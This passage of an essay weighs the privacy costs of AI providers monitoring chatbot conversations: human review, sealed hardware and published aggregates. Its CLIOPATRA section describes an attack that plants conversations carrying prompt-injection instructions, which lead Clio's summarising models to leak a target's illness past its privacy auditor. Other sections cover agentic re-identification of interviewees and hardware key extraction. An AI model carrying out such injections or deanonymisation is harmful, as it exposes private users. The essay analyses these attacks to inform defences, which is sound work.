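A count need not cause any of this harm if the software discards its labels. The danger arises when the provider also sends those labels to its enforcement team, which is probably the cheapest way to build the system.

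Lawsuits may also push providers to act on more of their flags. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families are suing OpenAI over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that public-relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes their account. A provider facing such claims has a reason to report cases it is unsure about. If it does, more of the people it reports will be harmless. Futurism also raised the possibility that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and get armed police sent to the enemy's house.

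### Text given for an answer

Another objection concerns the purpose of the reading. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, holds that privacy means information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it. Her later work describes each movement by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about a drug habit the patient disclosed in confidence, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient can object even though the habit was never a complete secret.

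Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to protect herself at a protest. She sends the question to the provider to get an answer. If the provider also scores the question for signs of violence, the recipient is the same, but the terms on which she shared it have changed. That change explains how she can object to a company reading words she sent it, which is hard to explain if privacy means only secrecy. If the provider forwards the conversation to the police, the recipient changes too, and her complaint becomes much stronger. Futurism reported an angry reaction in 2025 when OpenAI explained that it might refer threats to law enforcement, so at least some users thought they had shared their conversations on different terms.

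Nissenbaum's theory compares a new practice with an existing norm, and chatbots may be too new to have a settled one. She treats a departure from a norm as grounds for suspicion, but a new practice can overcome that suspicion if it serves the values of the setting better than the old one did. For example, doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases, and most patients probably don't consider the resulting statistics a betrayal, partly because patients benefit from them too.

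A monthly count of requests for help with pathogens could pass the same test if the provider used the labels for nothing else. Referring individual users to the police needs a separate justification.

### Readable at someone else's discretion

The political philosopher Philip Pettit asks readers to imagine a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. Pettit concludes that the slave is not free, and calls this condition domination. In *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015), Andrew Roberts argues that a loss of privacy is bad partly because it gives other people this kind of power. On this view, a user is worse off if the provider can open their chats at any time, even if it never does.

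This names what was wrong in Macnish's story of the diary: even while it stayed shut, its owner depended on the stranger's good behaviour.

Providers have a lot of discretion. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes companies deciding, largely in private, whether to send alarming conversations to the police. One case involved an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. Christakis adds that, even without a government demand, the same stored conversation could become evidence in a lawsuit or be obtained by hackers.

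Pettit objects only to arbitrary power, meaning power that the people subject to it cannot control. A court can imprison people without dominating them if the law binds it and they can contest its decisions. By that standard, outside audits and an independent appeal would reduce the domination even if the provider kept its technical access. An appeal that the provider decides alone and will not reopen would reduce it much less.

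This argument applies almost as strongly to a provider that holds readable text but counts nothing, which weakens it as an objection to telemetry. Someone who finds the domination account convincing has more reason to want to run a model on their own computer, or on hardware the provider can't open, than to oppose monthly totals.

### When people do the reading

In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the American law professor Matthew Tokson argued that people lose privacy to human observers, so they don't lose it when only automated systems handle their information. Posner started from much the same premise, but Tokson used it to restrain the government. American courts had often held that people who hand information to a company give up constitutional protection for it. Tokson answered that if no employee has seen the information, they have not given up their privacy in it.

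On Tokson's view, a fully automated count causes no loss of privacy, which is a large concession to defenders of telemetry. But someone who loses an account because of a mistaken flag is still harmed, whether or not philosophers classify that as a privacy harm. And once an employee or contractor reads the conversation, Tokson's reason for calling it private no longer applies.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported in September that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations, and rate the replies. The ratings were meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, for instance by making it less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human. The contractors did not see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

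Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, explains that the contractors could also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. OpenAI removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, but says the model can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when there is not much context. A conversation may still include a person's town, illness and profession after their name is removed.

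Other companies besides OpenAI do this. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, and Constantin adds that Anthropic does so for users who have switched the setting on. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, though some projects allow them access to it.

According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), Project Lily operates entirely apart from the teams that look for threats of harm, so it is not an example of safety monitoring. Its contractors check the chatbot's replies for things like condescension and emojis, while safety reviewers judge the user and can ban someone or start the process that leads to a call to the police.

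Users also have different rights over the two kinds of review. OpenAI lets people opt out of having their chats used to improve its models, but it lists abuse investigations as a separate reason for human access and offers no opt-out from those. Even a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't use for training, may stay on its systems for 30 days for safety purposes.

Like safety review, a telemetry duty could not let users opt out, because a count that dangerous users could avoid would be nearly worthless. It could also involve many human readers. If people spent five minutes on each of the 100,000 flagged conversations in the earlier example, they would need about 8,300 hours a month, or roughly 50 full-time reviewers. That is fewer than the hundreds of people in Project Lily, so the cost would not prevent a large provider from using human reviewers.

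### People who stop asking

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT's users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Users who find out may start to censor themselves. EFF warns that without privacy protections people "would be chilled" in using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. OpenAI's advice tends to have a similar effect, since it asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

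The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracks monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda, dirty bombs and jihad. Penney chose the articles using a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

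The method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend before an event with the trend after it. A simple version is

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the disclosures, $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on, and $e_t$ is whatever the trend lines leave unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the sudden change in June 2013, and $\beta_3$ measures the change in the slope afterwards. Penney found that both were negative, meaning that traffic dropped at once and that its earlier growth did not resume.

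Monthly views of the articles had risen from a low of about 2.2 million to about 3.0 million just before the disclosures. Within two months they had fallen back to about 2.2 million, and 14 months later they were still below 2.5 million. The drop was larger for subjects that respondents to a separate survey considered especially sensitive. It was much smaller for a comparison group of articles about American security agencies, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading probably doesn't explain the result.

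The news might explain part of the fall in reading. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the fall look steeper. Monthly totals also can't show who stopped reading or why. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect, around 5%, when they studied Google searches for sensitive terms after the same disclosures. The Snowden story was also about a secret government programme and was front-page news for months, whereas few people will ever hear about a provider's malware classifier.

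There is less research on AI users. For *It's a Fair Game* (2024), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used chatbots built on large language models. Some avoided tasks that required personal data or edited the data out by hand, while others accepted the risk because they wanted the answer. Nineteen interviews can't show how common either response is, and nobody seems to have repeated Penney's design on chatbot traffic, although providers have the data to do it. Cox reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so worries about being read have not driven most people away. But many of those users could still be leaving out their most embarrassing questions, which a user count wouldn't show.

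Self-censorship would also distort telemetry. If news of the monitoring led half of all malware writers to switch to models on their own computers, the reported figure would fall by half, and officials might think the danger had also fallen.

### What users have already accepted

A defender can reply that anyone who uses a hosted model has agreed to some reading, because the model can't answer a question without processing it. OpenAI also discloses that it scans for abuse and that authorised people may see content. EFF itself says in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* that most AI tools require some sacrifice of privacy, and it tells users to weigh the risks against the benefits. This reply is fairly strong for a routine malware check that leads only to a count.

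It is weaker when users don't know what they have accepted. When Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that humans might read their chats, the company did not respond until after the story came out, when it pointed to a help page. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) describes research that found six leading American companies fed users' inputs back into their models, often with unclear privacy documents. Christakis concludes that users typically cannot assess who may have access to their conversations. This may also be a legal problem in Europe. According to Constantin, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient couldn't identify them.

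Clearer notices would help with that, but people who agree to one use of a text have not agreed to every use. The companies recognise this. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an opt-out from training for people who are happy for ChatGPT to read and answer their messages.

A legal duty to report counts would also take away a choice that some users now have. A person or business that dislikes one provider's monitoring can look for another provider or negotiate an exemption. If the law required every provider to classify every conversation, users could refuse only by giving up hosted models. Their consent would then be a poor justification for the inspection. The approval of an elected legislature would be a better one, but the legislature would have to defend the inspection openly instead of pointing to terms of service that few people read.

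Many conversations also concern people who never accepted the provider's terms. When Maria asked Claude to improve her letter about the mould, she gave it the name of her landlord, Mr Hobbs, and her complaints about him, though he may never have used a chatbot.

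## The view that content can be classified where no one can look

Mr Hobbs would have less to complain about if nobody at the provider could open Maria's letter. Some engineers think software could still classify it. They accept that the software has to read the text to produce a count, but they want to run it in sealed hardware that the provider can't look into. The provider could then learn that about 95 people asked for help with malware without being able to read any of their conversations.

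Tetali leads the team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for engineers, he argues that people wrongly assume safety requires broad visibility into users' data. He says technical limits on access give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy, and can support safety checks "without making routine human access the default". The word "routine" allows exceptions, and much of the argument about these systems is over how large those exceptions are.

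### How sealed processing works

On an ordinary server the model computes on plaintext, so anyone who administers the machine can read users' words in its memory.

Sealed processing relies on the processor to protect data. The chip generates a key that never leaves it and uses that key to encrypt whatever a sealed program writes to memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled bytes. Intel and AMD sell processors that can seal a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Nvidia's H100, a chip for running AI models, has a mode that encrypts data on its way from the processor and blocks outside access to the H100's own memory. Engineers also remove the usual means of access, such as remote logins and administrator accounts.

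A remote user can't see whether a server is sealed or what it is running, so attestation provides evidence of both. The server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone altered a single line. It then puts the fingerprint in a report, with a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's software sends the request only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the approved program.

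A genuine report isn't enough by itself, because an impostor could forward a sealed machine's report together with the impostor's own encryption key. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper describing an open design for sealed AI services, deals with this by tying the key to the report. At start-up the machine creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key $k$, which anyone can use to send it encrypted messages. The signed report then includes

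$$\big(m,\; h(r \,\|\, k)\big),$$

where $m$ is the fingerprint of the software, $r$ is a fresh random number, $h$ is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint, and $\|$ means that $r$ and $k$ are joined end to end. The user's software recomputes $h(r \,\|\, k)$ from the key it received. If an impostor has swapped the key, the two values differ and the software stops before it sends the prompt.

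The fingerprint is of little use unless people know which program it belongs to, so operators publish the fingerprints of approved programs in a public log designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. If the source code is also public, and anyone can rebuild exactly the same program from it, an outsider can trace a fingerprint back to the code and look for code that saves conversations.

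Some systems add a key service that also runs in sealed hardware. It holds the keys to the encrypted data and releases them only to programs with approved fingerprints. The operator can store and move the data, but can't open it with a program of its own choosing.

### Google's private analytics

Google has built all of these parts into a working system for studying how people use AI features. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) treats the company running the system as a possible attacker that may watch the processing, or interfere with it, to learn about an individual. The paper does trust the chip's manufacturer, and assumes the manufacturer won't collude with the operator.

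Google has used the system with Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech. Suppose Maria records a meeting with her solicitor about the mould while her phone is taking part in a study of what people record. The phone fetches a public key from the key service and checks that the service's software appears in the public log. It then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the upload and the privacy settings they must use. The policy must also be in the log, so Google can't show Maria's phone a different policy from everyone else's.

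Google stores the encrypted upload. When a sealed program later requests the key, the key service checks the program's attestation against Maria's policy. A language model, the version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), then reads the transcript and assigns it a topic. The model handles one upload at a time, and the software resets it afterwards so that nothing from Maria's meeting carries over to the next transcript. Google runs the model on servers because models small enough for a phone would label the transcripts less well.

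Other sealed programs limit how much each upload can contribute, add up the topics and apply differential privacy. The key service releases a key to the result only after these steps. Google's analyst receives a chart of topics and their approximate frequencies.

The privacy guarantee is slightly looser than the one defined earlier:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

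The added $\delta$ is normally a tiny number that allows for rare cases in which the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails. Here $D$ and $D'$ also differ by one upload instead of one person, so the protection is weaker for anyone who uses the app a lot. If Maria uploads 30 transcripts, the limit on what the results can reveal about all of them together is $30\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one transcript can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 1.1, while all 30 together can change it by a factor of up to about 20. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system group uploads by person, using an identifier that stays inside the encrypted part.

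A dishonest operator could try to remove the noise by running the same count many times and averaging the results. A thousand runs would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to about 0.04, too little to hide anything. The key service therefore keeps a record of past use and enforces the policy's limit on how many results each upload may be included in. The record is in the same database as the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped it would destroy the keys as well.

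An operator could also surround Maria's upload with 99 fakes, subtract their known contents from an exact total, and be left with hers. The noise prevents that, but Cheu and colleagues also found a subtler version of the attack. The system automatically sets its limit on contributions at the 83rd percentile of the data. If an attacker submits 82 fake uploads with one topic each and 17 with two topics each, Maria's upload falls at the 83rd percentile, and the limit reveals whether she had one topic or two. They prevented this by applying differential privacy to the percentile as well. This is much better than a promise not to look, because the designers worked out how their own employer might cheat.

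Their description of the Recorder deployment doesn't give the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, or the share of transcripts that Gemma labelled correctly. It is good evidence that such a system can run in a real product, but it doesn't show how strong a Recorder user's protection is or how far an analyst should trust the chart.

### Counting malware requests inside the seal

Google's system could produce the March malware count with few changes. Each user's device would upload its interactions under a policy that allows one monthly count. Inside the sealed machine, Gemma would judge whether the user asks for help with malware in each interaction. A sealed program would then count the flags and add noise, so the provider might receive the figure 97 when the true number was 95. Both $f$ and $g$ would run inside the seal, and only the noisy total would come out. A language model would still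 judge the request from the person who asked for a port scanner, but nobody at the provider could find out how it answered.

An access policy can link several programs, so a stronger model could recheck flagged conversations more closely, as rare events require. No human reviewer would then see the 100,000 wrongly flagged conversations in the earlier example. The planned identifiers would also let the software limit each person to one flag without showing staff the list of accounts.

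Nobody could check the labels by hand, though, the way reviewers checked a small sample of Clio's summaries. Engineers could test the classifier on invented or donated conversations, or have another model check its work inside the seal. Neither method would reliably detect the one-in-a-million error rate that doubled the estimate in the earlier example. The added privacy of the seal therefore makes it harder to know whether the count is right.

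Capacity is less of a worry because Google designed the system to take in billions of uploads a day, far more than the example's 100 million a month. However, that target doesn't show how many uploads a language model could label. Cheu and colleagues are adding H100 chips so they can use models with more than 20 billion parameters.

A bigger difficulty is that chatbot requests, unlike Recorder transcripts, go to the provider to be answered. Maria's transcript starts on her phone, and Google may have no other reason to receive it. But if the chatbot runs on an ordinary server, the provider already has her letter to Mr Hobbs in plaintext, so sealing the count protects very little. A malware writer could also use software that skips the separate upload. Both problems become smaller if the chatbot itself runs in sealed hardware with the classifier beside it.

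### Sealing the chatbot

Apple set the pattern in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the server side of Apple Intelligence. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple runs the models on its own chips in an environment that supports attestation, and publishes the server software in a log. An outside company relays the requests, so someone who broke into one server couldn't link a question to the internet address it came from. Google and Meta also have sealed AI services in production, according to the LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. The post adds that users still have to trust the chip manufacturer, outside network operators and the system that monitors for abuse.

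The OpenPcc project used hardware that anyone can buy. Its prototype runs Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a server with a recent Intel processor and one H100 GPU. After each request it wipes the prompt and the model's cached calculations, because other researchers have shown that this kind of cache can be enough to reconstruct what the user typed.

The project tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and compared them with the same service without the sealing. Sealing increased the wait for the first piece of the answer by a median of 6.73%, and the model then produced text a median of 3.78% more slowly. The wait rose most, by 28.9%, for a single very short prompt, because the model had so little work to do that the fixed delays made up a larger share of the total. Attestation takes about two seconds, but one report stays valid for five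 minutes, so a user doesn't have to wait for it on every message.

Few people would notice such delays. But the test used a small model on one chip, while the largest models run across many chips that constantly exchange data. The test doesn't show how much sealing would slow those models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that a small group of business customers had begun testing Private Inference, which runs OpenAI's models in sealed hardware. It is part of Private Intelligence, a set of business products that OpenAI introduced in September (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The pilot is at the alpha stage, and OpenAI has given no date for a general release. OpenAI's business page describes Private Intelligence in one line, as offering "privacy and control for sensitive business work". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”*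 (2026), cites a fuller product page, which promises "verifiable" controls and doesn't yet give a price. Neither news report mentions public source code or measured overheads, so for now Private Inference is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of what the technology can do.

Those intentions go beyond business customers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* says that the company wants users' data to remain private "even from OpenAI", and lists ChatGPT and future consumer devices among the products involved. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previews Private Safety Processing, a companion system for detecting misuse across several interactions without retaining customers' text.

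### When the hardware leaks

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but an operator can still observe the machine from outside. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet protect against leaks through the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs or the pattern in which they use memory. These leaks, known as side channels, could be a particular problem for telemetry. If flagged conversations go to a second, slower model, an operator might be able to identify them by how long they take, without decrypting them. Engineers could hide the difference by processing conversations in large mixed batches or padding them to the same length, though this would be slower and use more computing power.

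Physical attacks are more serious. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere described an attack called TEE.fail. They used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, to extract secret keys from sealed Intel and AMD machines. On Intel machines, these included keys for signing attestation reports, which let an attacker make an ordinary server look like a sealed one. Intel and AMD don't claim to defend against people who tamper with the machine itself. That limit is reasonable when a customer trusts a cloud company to keep its servers physically secure, but it is much less reassuring when the seal is meant to keep out the provider, which has physical access to the machines.

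Engineers have some good replies. A provider can rent sealed machines from another company, so that cheating would require both companies to cooperate. A relay like Apple's makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised machine. Manufacturers can revoke stolen keys once they learn of the theft. The alternative today is usually a server whose administrators can read users' requests without any special device. Cryptographic methods that avoid trusting the hardware are still too slow for large models.

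Still, these replies work only if people keep the hardware up to date and users' software requires it. The OpenPcc prototype accepts machines whose security status is "OutOfDate". That may be convenient for a research project, but a company protecting medical records should probably reject such machines.

### Who checks the code

An attestation report identifies the running program to the user's software, but only a person with access to the code can find out whether that program deserves trust. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes its server programs but only some of the source code and build process, so outsiders can examine what runs but can't rebuild it. Google has published neither programs nor source code for Private AI Compute, its sealed service for running large models, and Anthropic has published neither for a design it described in 2025. Google has released the code for the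 private analytics system, which is separate from Private AI Compute.

The same paper objects that Apple and Google each run the service and control the hardware used to verify it. This is a strong objection to Apple's design, since Apple both makes and certifies the chips. The paper is less clear about Google, because its text makes the same objection but its comparison table rates Google as fully separating the two roles.

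An operator that publishes its current code can still run different code later. In the analytics system, each upload carries the policy that applied when it left the phone, so Google can't open old transcripts with a new program. Future uploads have less protection. A phone checks that a policy is in the log, but policies are logged without any review of what they permit. Google could add one that permitted a more intrusive analysis, and phones running its software could start sending data under it. Outsiders could discover this if someone was reading the log.

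The check on the user's side has a similar weakness. When someone uses a chatbot through a website, the page that verifies the provider's servers comes from the provider itself, which could send one targeted user a page that skips the check. A bank that connects through software it wrote itself is less exposed to this, because its own software runs the check.

Engineers reply that a provider is much less likely to cheat if the public could see it cheating. They could strengthen this deterrent by requiring an outside auditor to sign each new version, or by making devices wait a week before accepting it. But the delay would be dangerous if the new version fixed a security hole. Tetali lists software updates among unsolved challenges, along with incidents and appeals.

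### Choosing what to look for

Even if the chips are sound and the code is public, the classifier may be set to detect the wrong things. In Google's system, the operator supplies Gemma's prompt when the program runs. Cheu and colleagues leave the prompt out of the access policy because their privacy guarantee holds for any prompt. Google could therefore switch from asking what a recording was about to asking whether the speaker seemed to be planning a protest, and the log would not show the change.

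Differential privacy would still hide each speaker but not the total, and a government might be very interested to learn that discussion of protests had doubled since last month. Engineers could fix this by putting the prompt's fingerprint in the policy and publishing the prompt. The policies already specify privacy settings, so this looks like a modest change.

A published question can produce unfair answers even if it sounds neutral. A classifier that asks "Does this person ask for help with a weapon?" might flag novelists far more often than chemists. If the provider also published the classifier, outsiders could test it on their own examples without seeing anybody's conversations, which would improve on current practice. But malware writers could run the same tests and reword their requests until they passed. Even with attestation, a provider would have to decide how much secrecy the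 classifier needs.

Mistakes about individuals are also harder to correct when nobody can read the conversations. If the sealed system sends flags to an enforcement team as well as producing a total, a novelist whose account is wrongly closed will want a person to read the conversation. The novelist could share it voluntarily, but would then give up the privacy the system was supposed to provide to correct the system's error.

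Faisal's headline that OpenAI's models can work on data "Without Seeing It" is too strong, because the model processes the plaintext, as does any classifier beside it. But the provider need not see that text, as long as the hardware is secure, its manufacturer doesn't collude with the provider, and outsiders check the code. This substantially helps people who fear curious employees or dislike depending on a company's good behaviour, because the company would have to break the hardware or change its code in public before it could read their chats. It does much less for people who object to any machine judging what they write.

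## Whether published aggregates hide individuals from outsiders

People who object to a machine judging their conversations usually still accept that aggregation hides them from strangers. A newspaper reader who sees a single national total, such as 95 people asking for help with malware in March, almost certainly can't tell who those people were. Aggregation is less certain to hide people in detailed tables of counts, and researchers have shown that it can fail in the written summaries that systems like Clio produce.

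### What a count can give away

Mehta (2026) points out in *CanaryBench* that counts and averages can't leak a phone number, or any other string, word for word. A summary can, because a model writes it after processing people's conversations and can repeat anything they contain. Any number from 0 to 100 million fits into 27 bits, whereas two sentences of English carry several hundred bits, enough for someone's name and illness.

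Published counts can still expose an individual if readers can subtract one count from another. Suppose a provider reports 14 malware requests from a company's staff, and another table reports 13 from the company's staff outside Leeds. If the Leeds office has only one employee, readers can tell that this person made the remaining request.

Leaving small counts out of a table doesn't always hide them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. Readers can infer that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the table omits that category. Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

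Differential privacy makes subtraction much less useful. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the company's 14 and 13 might appear as 12 and 15.

### Planting conversations beside a target's

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and tried to extract one person's illness from its summaries. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or social media. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses, the minimum cluster size it will publish and a list of diseases the target might have. The attacker can read the published summaries, open accounts and send conversations, as any member of the public can.

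The attacker sends conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio clusters them together. They also contain instructions for Clio's models to keep medical details in the summary (prompt injection). The attacker sends one conversation fewer than the minimum cluster size. If the target's conversation joins the cluster, the cluster reaches the minimum and Clio publishes a summary. Otherwise Clio discards the cluster. A published summary therefore confirms to the attacker that the target is in the cluster, even though the minimum is meant to hide individuals.

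Annamalai and colleagues placed each of 100 invented medical chats among 1,000 WildChat conversations and ran Clio with four families of models. Guessing the disease from age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The table shows the attacker's results when it always guessed and when it guessed only if a matching summary named a disease.

| Models running Clio | Right when always guessing | Targets with a confident guess | Confident guesses that were right |
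|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

These figures come from a simple search for disease names. When a language model read the summaries instead, the success rate of an attacker who always guesses rose to between 39% and 81%.

Clio's automated privacy auditor should have stopped the worst summaries, but it stopped none. In a later run, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters. The auditor rated none of them unacceptable and gave its top score to more than half, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. A colleague who already knew about the patient's cough could identify the patient from such a summary, though a stranger probably couldn't, and the auditor can't take into account what colleagues already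 know.

Annamalai and colleagues also disguised the leaks as harmless requests, which a human reviewer would have less reason to remove. With Claude models, this cut the share of the attacker's summaries containing the target's age, gender or symptoms from 100% to about 15%, but the confident guesses were still all correct.

The attack worked much less often on larger datasets, because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker could make a confident guess about 26 of the 100 targets when the dataset had 1,000 conversations, 8 when it had 10,000 and 2 when it had 100,000. Both guesses in the largest dataset were right, which would be serious if the targets were real patients, but two cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

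A smaller test suggests that the problem isn't limited to medicine. The attacker extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 invented coding chats. However, those chats included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made Clio's first summary more likely to include it.

### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and commented on how feasible the attack was. The company said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to the system.

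Anthropic gave a fuller public answer in August 2026, in the appendix to its pilot with outside researchers. It considers planted conversations possible, but thinks the effort would far outweigh the reward. An attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates until afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

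Sampling is probably the best of these defences. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations at random from a month's 100 million, the target's conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. An attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to send about 20,000, and would still usually fail because the target's conversation wasn't sampled.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that abusers already send huge numbers of conversations. Anthropic's argument has a gap on the first point. Anthropic says it reviews each study closely with the researchers, but a researcher could propose an innocent study and privately tell a friend when it would run.

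Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the finished clusters, two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They couldn't identify any users, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that a curious reader can't easily identify people from the published clusters. The test provides little evidence about attacks that use planted conversations, because the specialists started work after Clio had produced its output, and Anthropic hired no one to try such an attack. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which would make such attacks harder.

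A telemetry law would weaken two of Anthropic's defences. A count of rare dangers would probably have to include every interaction, so sampling would no longer protect anyone. Anthropic also argues that combining several studies won't help an attacker, because each uses a different sample and period. It says it would reconsider if it followed usage over time, as monthly telemetry would.

Plain counts would remove the most dangerous part of the attack, since no model would write a summary for the attacker to manipulate. But an attacker could still defeat a minimum group size by planting chats. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts chats with five classifiers, each with up to 333 fixed labels, and publishes only results aggregated over 100 users. Suppose an attacker used 99 accounts to send chats that would receive a rare label. If that label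 then appeared in the results, at least one other person's chat must have received it. Annamalai and colleagues outline this kind of attack but have not carried it out.

### Secrets in quoted examples

A summary that quotes users can expose them even when no one is attacking the system. Mehta tested this by planting invented email addresses, phone numbers and other secrets in 3,000 artificial conversations, then sorting the conversations into clusters. One program summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it.

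Of the 52 clusters that contained planted secrets, 50 (96%) had summaries that leaked at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets leaked, about one in 36, because each summary quoted very little of its cluster. Almost every summary was therefore unsafe to publish, although any one user's risk was fairly low.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and masked text that looked like an email address, phone number or other known pattern. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test favored the masking rules because they covered the patterns of the planted secrets. They would miss a phrase such as "the only midwife on the island". The 96% figure doesn't apply to Clio, which writes new descriptions instead of quoting. Mehta recommends against quoting users in published analytics and suggests using only statistics for especially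 sensitive subjects.

### Conversations with the names removed

A provider could instead give outsiders the conversations with personal details removed, but this protects people much less than a count does. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They deleted messages in which people stated facts such as their age or religion, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest.

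The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The first 5% of a history was often enough to determine the country and gender. Some countries were easy to guess from the language, since a history in Portuguese suggests Brazil. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tested text still contained place names, which would have made the country easier to guess.

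The errors could also harm people, because someone who received the logs might believe false things about some users while learning the truth about others. The model misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

Details of a person's work can identify them even when their country and gender would not. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI, with the participants' consent. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how a model with web search matched scientists' accounts of their projects to published papers, which identified the likely interviewees. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied the method to all 1,250 transcripts and found verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a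 small group in 53 of them, about 4%. If Anthropic had published only the number of interviews, the model would have had no such details to search for.

### Summaries written from noisy keywords

In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to keep written summaries while mathematically limiting what the summaries reveal. Like Clio, *Urania* starts with embeddings. It groups them with a differentially private version of k-means, which adds noise so that no single conversation can shift a cluster's centre much. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.

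For each remaining cluster, a language model assigns each conversation in a sample up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone, so an instruction planted in a conversation to reveal someone's illness never reaches it.

Each noisy step uses up part of the privacy guarantee, and the parts add up:

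$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{clusters}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sizes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{keywords}}.$$

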